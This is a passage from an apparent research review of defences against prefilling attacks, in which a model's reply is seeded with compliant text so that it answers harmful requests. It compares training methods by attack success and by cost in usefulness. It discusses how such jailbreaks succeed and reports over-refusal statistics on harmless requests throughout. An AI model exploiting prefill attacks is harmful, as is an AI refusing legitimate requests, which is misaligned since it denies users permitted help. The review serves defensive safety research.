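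| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 36% |
| Attention matching | 46% | 36% |
| Activation matching | 50% | 80% |
| Output matching | 0% | 0% |
| Output and feed-forward matching | 0% | 0% |

With 50 pairs, attention matching's six-point gain on Llama amounts to three prompts, and the rate on Gemma did not change. Both results are what one would expect from a loss with no signal. The last row is consistent with this too. The feed-forward part of that combination also covers only the request, so the zeros must come from the output part.

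A loss that starts at its minimum should not change the model, yet Gemma's attack success rate rose from 36% to 80% after activation matching. That is a difference of 22 prompts, too many to put down to chance. Gautam and colleagues describe the results of the internal methods as hovering around the baseline and do not explain this one. Something other than the loss as they define it must have altered the model, and activation matching also lowered Llama's general-knowledge score. Until someone finds the cause, it would be a mistake to read the 80% as evidence that matching activations makes models easier to attack.

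The zeros for output matching are strong results, but they don't show that prefilling never works. The metric is the difference between compliance rates with and without a prefill, and the paper does not give those two rates. A model that complied with 10% of requests in both cases would also score 0%. Even if all 50 attacks in the test failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 7% (95% confidence). Each request was also tested with only one prefill, whereas a real attacker can try many.

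Output training on fixed replies may also be less robust to attackers who adapt. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, using requests rewritten as jailbreaks. According to their abstract, models trained by output matching on fixed replies resisted 87% of these attacks on average, while models trained on their own fresh replies resisted nearly 99%. Han and colleagues argue that training on fixed replies leads a model to memorise the surface form of the training examples.

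In their version, the model under training replies to the altered prompt, and a frozen copy that is given only the clean prompt scores every token of that reply. They did not apply this method to prefills, but it would suit prefill training. The frozen copy would score the second and third words of the reply as well as the first, whereas the output loss above does not directly train those later words.

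A low score also doesn't show that a model judges prefills by their content. The output loss is lowest when the model ignores the prefill, whatever the prefill contains. Gupta and colleagues found that hints pointing to the right answer lost about as much influence as hints pointing to a wrong one, under all four methods they tried. The prefill training used only harmful requests, so the model had even less opportunity to learn the difference.

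### What the comparison leaves untested

Only the runs with output matching included the refusal term, and no run used it alone. In other experiments, ordinary refusals do little against prefills, so the term probably explains at most a small part of the gap, but this experiment can't rule out a larger effect.

More importantly, the losses act at different positions. Output matching trains the model's predictions along the prefill, while attention matching trains attention within the request, where the prefill has no effect. The result is good evidence against matching attention over the request, but it has no bearing on a penalty on attention from reply tokens to the prefill, because those tokens come after the prefill and can attend to it.

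Attention matching could in principle move to those positions. Take a refusal written directly after a request, and the same refusal written after the request and a harmful prefill. The refusal's tokens appear in both versions, so their attention patterns can be compared. In the clean version their attention to the prefill is zero, simply because there is no prefill. If the altered version puts a share $M$ of its attention on the prefill and divides the rest in the same proportions as before, the divergence works out as

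$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\ln\left(1-\tfrac{M}{2}\right) + (1-M)\ln\frac{1-M}{1-M/2} + M \ln 2\right]$$

This is 0 when $M = 0$, about 0.03 when $M = 0.08$, and about 0.27 when $M = 0.6$. Attention matching therefore includes an attention penalty when it is moved to the refusal. Unlike the generic penalty, it also specifies where the displaced attention should go, which is wherever the model attends when it refuses without a prefill. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental result. The loss would share a weakness of the generic penalty, because it would train attention only in replies that are already refusals.

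An experiment by Gautam and colleagues suggests that the choice of text to compare would matter. They tried to train Gemma-3-27B to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers, by matching its internals on text that included one of the model's own replies. After 20 rejections on everyday prompts, 62% of the original model's replies showed high distress, compared with between 85% and 90% after training with the three internal methods. The researchers attribute this to the clean version containing only the question, which left most of the matched text without a counterpart. Comparing identical refusals would avoid that problem.

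### Sycophancy training and prefills

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training against one problem helps with another. They trained Gemma-3-27B against sycophancy by matching its feed-forward activity, with no prefills in the data. Its prefill attack rate on ClearHarm requests fell from 52% to 34%. Output matching reduced the rate to 34% with jailbreak data and 40% with the repeated-rejection data. The baseline is higher than the 36% in the main comparison because the test requests were different.

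Feed-forward matching helps here even though it gets no training signal from prefills themselves. In sycophancy training, the user's suggestion can come before text that both versions share, so there is a difference for the loss to correct. Gautam and colleagues think the model learns to resist confident, misleading context in general, including prefills.

That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Gautam and colleagues tested this on one model, and they say in their informal summary that they "cherry-picked" the strongest methods for the comparison. The measure could also fall because a model has become more willing to comply without a prefill. This probably did not happen with sycophancy training, which barely changed the success rate of ordinary jailbreaks (from 0.49 to 0.47).

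It is harder to tell whether the model trained on repeated rejection became less safe, because the paper describes its change from 0.49 to 0.87 on ClearHarm as a rise in successful attacks in one place and a rise in refusals in another. If the first description is right, the model became much less safe while its prefill score improved. Separate compliance rates with and without the prefill would show whether this happened.

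## What the defences cost in usefulness

A defence against prefilling can make a model less useful in three ways. The model's general ability may fall, making its answers worse on every subject. It may over-refuse, turning down harmless requests, usually because they look a little like harmful ones. Or it may stop continuing harmless prefills, so that a developer who starts a reply with an opening bracket no longer gets the rest of a JSON file. The evidence covers the first problem fairly well and the second unevenly. None of the results below measures the third for a trained defence.

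The measured loss of usefulness depends heavily on the test. Recovery training lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on a general test of usefulness by only 2.3 points. In a later study, Llama-2-7B answered 30% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests after recovery training, down from 72%.

### What the benchmarks can detect

In AlpacaEval, a model answers 805 everyday instructions, and an automated judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. The win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. A drop could mean worse answers or more refusals, and the score doesn't show which. Few of the instructions sound dangerous, so a model could refuse many borderline requests and still score well.

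MMLU measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. Researchers often score it by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the answer letters, so the model never writes a reply and has no chance to refuse. GSM8K contains multi-step school mathematics problems. The model usually writes out its working, so GSM8K is more likely to show if the model has learned to break off mid-answer. Both tests can detect a loss of general ability, but they reveal almost nothing about over-refusal.

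XSTest and OKTest measure over-refusal. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. OKTest has 300 harmless questions containing words that often occur in harmful requests, though none of the results below use it. A model that never refuses gets a perfect score on the harmless prompts of either test, so the scores mean little without a measure of safety.

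None of the five tests normally supplies the start of the model's reply, so none can detect a failure to continue harmless prefills.

### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues reported that the AlpacaEval win rate fell by 2.3 points, from 51.8% to 49.5%. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the loss is small and may be partly chance. Their main results do not include a test of over-refusal.

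In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong compared the usefulness of models trained with recovery training and with their own method. They gave each model 50 harmless XSTest prompts and counted how many it answered, using a list of refusal phrases to identify refusals. They also measured its average accuracy on six short-answer tests of reading and common sense.

| Model | XSTest answered: original | Recovery training | Fail-closed | Accuracy: original | Recovery training | Fail-closed |
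|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72% | 30% | 46% | 58.5% | 57.0% | 57.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% | 26% | 92% | 61.2% | 59.1% | 61.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 98% | 40% | 88% | 61.2% | 45.5% | 60.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% | 100% | 76% | 67.5% | 51.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 98% | 96% | 68.4% | 64.2% | 68.0% |

Recovery training made three of the five models refuse most of the harmless prompts. One was Llama2-7B, so the small AlpacaEval loss that Qi and colleagues measured probably came with a lot of over-refusal that AlpacaEval couldn't detect. The recovery-trained models still answered at least 95.8% of 1,000 ordinary requests from Alpaca. Most users would notice little difference, but someone with an innocent question about poisons or computer security would often get a refusal.

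The accuracy tests also missed some of the damage, evidently because they required only short answers. Llama3-8B lost only 2.1 points of accuracy after recovery training, but its score on MT-Bench, which rates full replies in conversations on a scale up to 10, fell from 6.4 to 3.8.

Poor settings may explain part of this. Where no released model existed, Coalson and Hong used each method's recommended settings, and Qi and colleagues had developed theirs on Llama-2. On Gemma2-9B, recovery training lowered accuracy by 16 points and barely improved resistance to attacks that change the request, which suggests that the training went wrong on that model. Poor settings don't explain the results for Llama2-7B.

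The companion method of Qi and colleagues, which limits how much later fine-tuning can change the model's predictions for the first five tokens, can instead make the model learn its new task less well. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B-Chat solved 37.4% of the problems with this method and 41.7% without it, although the method made no real difference on Gemma-7B.

### Dual-objective training

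Zhao and colleagues, who added unlearning of the harmful reply to recovery training, also measured how each method affected the model's usefulness. The table shows accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, and the share of XSTest prompts refused.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: HellaSwag | Llama-3-8B: XSTest refused | Gemma-2-2B: HellaSwag | Gemma-2-2B: XSTest refused |
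|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 40.9% | 53.6% | 42.2% |
| DPO | 56.4% | 45.6% | 47.8% | 43.8% |
| Recovery training | 56.4% | 39.6% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| DOOR | 56.5% | 40.7% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 57.3% | 44.0% | 50.7% | 44.0% |

The losses in accuracy are small, apart from DPO's on Gemma. Combining recovery training with unlearning of the harmful reply lowers accuracy only slightly more than recovery training alone, and on Llama the weighted version, W-DOOR, keeps nearly all of the original accuracy. Zhao and colleagues think this is because W-DOOR trains less on unimportant words in the refusals.

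The XSTest figures are harder to interpret. The original Llama-3-8B refused 40.9% of prompts in Zhao and colleagues' test but only 2% in Coalson and Hong's. Zhao and colleagues describe the measure as refusals of benign queries, but the numbers look more like results on all 450 prompts, including the 200 harmful ones. A perfect model would then refuse 44.4%. If the figures do cover all the prompts, W-DOOR's rise to 44.0% could come from refusing more harmful prompts, more harmless ones or both, and it isn't good evidence of over-refusal.

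Even so, the two studies' results for recovery training differ. Coalson and Hong found that Llama3-8B refused 74% of the harmless prompts. A model that did this and also refused all the harmful prompts would refuse about 86% of the full set, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 39.6%. So their version of the training, with 400 harmful and 400 ordinary examples, produced much less over-refusal.

Stopping training as soon as the attacks fail may leave a model less useful than training it for longer. Zhao and colleagues tracked Gemma-2-2B over ten passes through the data. General ability usually fell in the first pass, along with the attack success rate. With most methods, ability then recovered and over-refusal often declined. With DPO, however, the loss of ability grew with further training.

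### Reasoning models

Zhou and colleagues also measured how RECAP and SARA, the two methods that train on prefilled reasoning, affect a model's usefulness. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and OR-Bench-hard has about 1,000 harmless prompts that strong models tend to refuse. For OR-Bench-hard and XSTest, the table gives helpfulness scores from an automated judge, where higher is better.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | OR-Bench-hard | XSTest |
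|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | None | 85.4 | 61.0 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| | RECAP | 86.1 | 62.3 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| | SARA | 86.3 | 61.7 | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen2-14B | None | 81.6 | 56.2 | 97.8 | 92.7 |
| | RECAP | 81.7 | 55.7 | 99.6 | 93.0 |
| | SARA | 81.3 | 56.6 | 96.8 | 93.8 |

Neither method meaningfully reduced the models' abilities, and both reduced the smaller model's over-refusal on XSTest. But RECAP lowered that model's score on Fortress, another over-refusal test, from 95.2 to 92.0. Before training, the larger model was already helpful on nearly all the harmless requests, but it gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the harmful ones. After training, it answered nearly all the harmful requests safely and was about as helpful as before on the harmless ones.

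The likely reason is that half of the 2,000 training requests were harmless ones chosen because models tend to refuse them, and the reward penalised refusing them. Safety training without this balance can make a model refuse more harmless requests. STAR-1, a supervised method trained only on its own safety dataset, lowered the smaller model's OR-Bench-hard score from 67.6 to 49.9.

### Methods that act inside the network

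Fail-closed alignment had little effect on general ability. Across the five models, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.9% and the average MT-Bench score from 6.6 to 6.3. The share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models answered fell further, from 92.4% to 79.6%. The paper's headline figure of 88.5% is higher because it averages XSTest with ordinary Alpaca requests, which nearly every model answers.

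The XSTest comparison also favours fail-closed alignment, because Coalson and Hong trained their models on 200 harmless XSTest prompts and tested them on the other 50, whereas recovery training used only Alpaca as harmless data. Fail-closed alignment did well with this advantage. The averages on XSTest were 58.8% for recovery training, 59.6% for DeepRefusal and 61.2% for latent adversarial training.

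Circuit breakers had little effect on usefulness in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. Llama-3-8B's HellaSwag accuracy went from 57.7% to 57.4%, and its XSTest refusals from 40.9% to 40.4%. But a model that produces gibberish when the circuit breaker triggers would lose points on HellaSwag only if ordinary questions triggered it too.

*INSEP* points out that a harm score counts evasive, incoherent and off-topic replies as safe, so a broken model can look well defended. Brugere and colleagues therefore also measured coherence, directness, over-refusal and MMLU. They report that INSEP retained usefulness and had the best composite score, averaged over eight models. A developer needs the separate scores too, because an incoherent model and one that refuses too much can get the same composite score.

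*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* found that some training methods reduce general performance more than others, so each method is worth checking separately. Gautam and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful prefills and scored its general performance from 0 to 1. The score was 0.594 before training, 0.586 after either output matching or attention matching, and 0.506 after activation matching.

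The paper's table labels these scores MMLU, but its caption and the main text describe them as G-eval, in which a language model rates the quality of answers. The label is probably wrong, since the paper elsewhere gives this model an MMLU accuracy of 0.664 before training.

Under either label, the 0.506 conflicts with the paper's claim that every model stayed within 0.02% of its original performance. The evidence for that claim comes from models trained against jailbreaks and sycophancy, not prefills. Even among those models, one Llama score fell from 0.436 to 0.423, so Gautam and colleagues may have meant 0.02 on the 0-to-1 scale, or two percentage points. Activation matching lowered performance by almost nine points and gave no protection against prefills.

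Output matching is the method worth considering, because it removed the whole measured effect of the attack with a loss of less than one point. However, there is no figure for over-refusal. The training data for plain output matching consisted of harmful requests with prefills and a collection of refusals, and included no harmless requests that the model should answer. Training on such data is likely to make a model refuse too much, and the 0.586 figure can't rule this out unless the harmless questions behind it included borderline ones.

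### Recovery examples in the prompt

A developer can also put recovery examples in the prompt instead of training on them, as Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) did in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. This relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from worked examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Each example had a harmful question and a reply that began to comply, then said "However" and refused.

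The tests covered nine open models, all now old, with six tokens of a compliant opening prefilled. On AdvBench, with a language model as judge, the average attack success rate was 62% with no examples, 50% with examples of replies that refused from the first word, and 11% with examples of replies that began to comply and then refused. This matches the result for training, where the second kind of example also helped much more than the first.

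The protection was limited. On SORRY-Bench, the average attack success rate fell only from 57% to 40%. Mistral-7B resisted two-token prefills fairly well but, even with the examples, failed most of the time against six-token prefills. Combining the prefill with a role-playing prompt raised the success rate on Vicuna-7B from 10% to at least 72%.

The examples also made most of the models much more likely to refuse harmless questions, and larger models were no better. Xue and colleagues blame the pretraining data, which they think contains too few texts that change course in this way. A simpler explanation is that every example in the prompt ended in a refusal, so a model that follows the pattern would refuse harmless questions too. An easy test would be to add some harmless questions with full answers to the prompt.

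### How harmless training data limits the damage

Coalson and Hong provide the clearest evidence that harmless training data helps keep a model useful, because they varied only the weight of that data in the loss. Raising the weight from 0 to 2 increased the share of harmless requests that Gemma2-2B answered from 40.8% to 94.5%. The attack success rate also rose, from 0.1% to 1.8%, but this increase is small compared with the gain in usefulness.

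Like Qi and colleagues, Coalson and Hong trained mostly on replies that the original model had written. When they used ready-made replies from other sources instead, attacks succeeded almost twice as often and the model answered fewer harmless requests. They suspect that some of the training is then wasted on teaching the model another writer's style.

Including ordinary requests in training may not be enough to prevent over-refusal. The recovery-trained Llama3-8B in Coalson and Hong's comparison answered 96.8% of Alpaca requests but only 26% of the XSTest prompts. Training on Alpaca kept the model helpful on similar requests but did not teach it to distinguish dangerous questions from ones that only sound dangerous. Most of the methods with less over-refusal included such borderline requests in training, though they also differ from recovery training in other ways.

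*INSEP* is a counterexample. Brugere and colleagues tried harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones, but selected Alpaca when they searched for the best training data. Their loss already rewards the model for treating harmful and harmless requests differently. They also leave out harmless requests that the original model refused, so the new model doesn't learn those mistaken refusals.

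Changing fewer weights can also help. When Coalson and Hong trained low-rank adapters with about 5% as many parameters as the full model, the share of harmless requests answered rose from 86.1% to 94.4% for Gemma2-9B and from 95.2% to 97.2% for Llama3-8B. Attack success rates stayed about the same.

### Harmless prefills

Ordinary harmless examples already give a model some practice with harmless prefills, because every loss term after the first trains it to continue a harmless opening. The model isn't told who wrote that opening, so a developer's prefill should still work if it reads like the start of a normal answer. This conclusion is inferred from the loss rather than measured.

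The argument is weaker for the prefills that developers find most useful. A chat model's answers to everyday requests seldom begin with a JSON bracket, a line of in-character dialogue or an unfinished sentence that stops just before a multiple-choice letter. Recovery examples teach the model that it can break off a reply and start again, and an unusual opening could make it do this even when the request is harmless.

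RECAP and SARA add prefills to harmless requests, but only prefills that the model has to reject. This could make the model less likely to build on correct partial reasoning that someone else supplied, and GSM8K scores measured without a prefill can't show whether it does. Output matching carries a similar risk because it rewards the model for ignoring any prefill.

The closest evidence comes from *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, where knocking out attention barely raised refusals of harmless requests with a prefill. That experiment involved no training, and counting refusals would miss the more likely failure, in which the model answers helpfully but ignores the prefilled opening bracket.

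A proper test would combine harmless and harmful requests with harmless and harmful prefills. When both are harmless, it would check whether the continuation is valid JSON, stays in character or gives only the letter of a multiple-choice answer, depending on the task. The results would matter most for open-weight models and for services that still accept prefills. A provider that has removed prefilling can ignore worse continuations of prefills, provided the model's own long answers don't suffer.

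### Why the figures can't produce a ranking

The table sets the protection against prefilling beside the measured costs. An arrow shows the change from the original model to the defended one.

| Defence | Model | Change under prefilling | Usefulness | Costs without a figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training, Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success 42.1% → 2.8% | AlpacaEval 51.8% → 49.5% | Over-refusal, harmless prefills |
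| Recovery training, Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Attack success 54.7% → 7.1% | HellaSwag 57.7% → 56.4%; XSTest refused 40.9% → 39.6% | Harmless prefills |
| W-DOOR, Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Attack success 54.7% → 3.4% | HellaSwag 57.7% → 57.3%; XSTest refused 40.9% → 44.0% | Harmless prefills |
| RECAP, Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | Safe answers 87.9% → 99.4% | MMLU-Pro 61.0 → 62.3; OR-Bench-hard 67.6 → 67.0 | Harmless prefills |
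| SARA, Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | Safe answers 87.9% → 97.4% | MMLU-Pro 61.0 → 61.7; OR-Bench-hard 67.6 → 91.2 | Harmless prefills |
| Fail-closed alignment, Coalson and Hong | Average of five | Attack success 49.6% → 21.7% | Accuracy 63.4% → 62.9%; XSTest answered 92.4% → 79.6% | Harmless prefills |
| Output matching, Gautam and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Extra compliance 52% → 0% | General score 0.594 → 0.586 | Over-refusal, harmless prefills |
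| INSEP, Brugere and colleagues | Average of eight | Harm score 0.339 → 0.036 | MMLU, over-refusal and answer quality; described as retained | Harmless prefills |
| Examples in the prompt, Xue and colleagues | Average of nine | Attack success 62% → 11% | Many more refusals of harmless questions | General ability, harmless prefills |

The numbers within a column can't be ranked against each other, because the rows use different kinds of prefill, from a few words of agreement to a stretch of unsafe reasoning, and the original models differ in how vulnerable they are to prefilling. The metrics also differ, since an attack success rate, a harm score and a rate of extra compliance measure different things.

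The choice of judge alone can greatly change the measured success rate. Xue and colleagues scored the same replies from an undefended Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench in two ways. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a success gave a rate of 73.1%. Using a language model to check for harmful content gave 22.9%, because many replies agreed to help but then provided nothing useful.

Results for the same defended model can vary widely between tests. Circuit breakers nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks on Llama-3-8B in their developers' test. When Zhao and colleagues tested the released model with their own prefills and judge, the success rate fell only from 54.7% to 33.8%.

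Comparisons within one study are much more reliable. W-DOOR resisted prefills better than plain recovery training on the same two models with the same judge, and SARA over-refused less than RECAP on the smaller of two reasoning models. To choose between defences from different studies, a developer would have to train them all on one model and test each with the same prefills and harmless requests.
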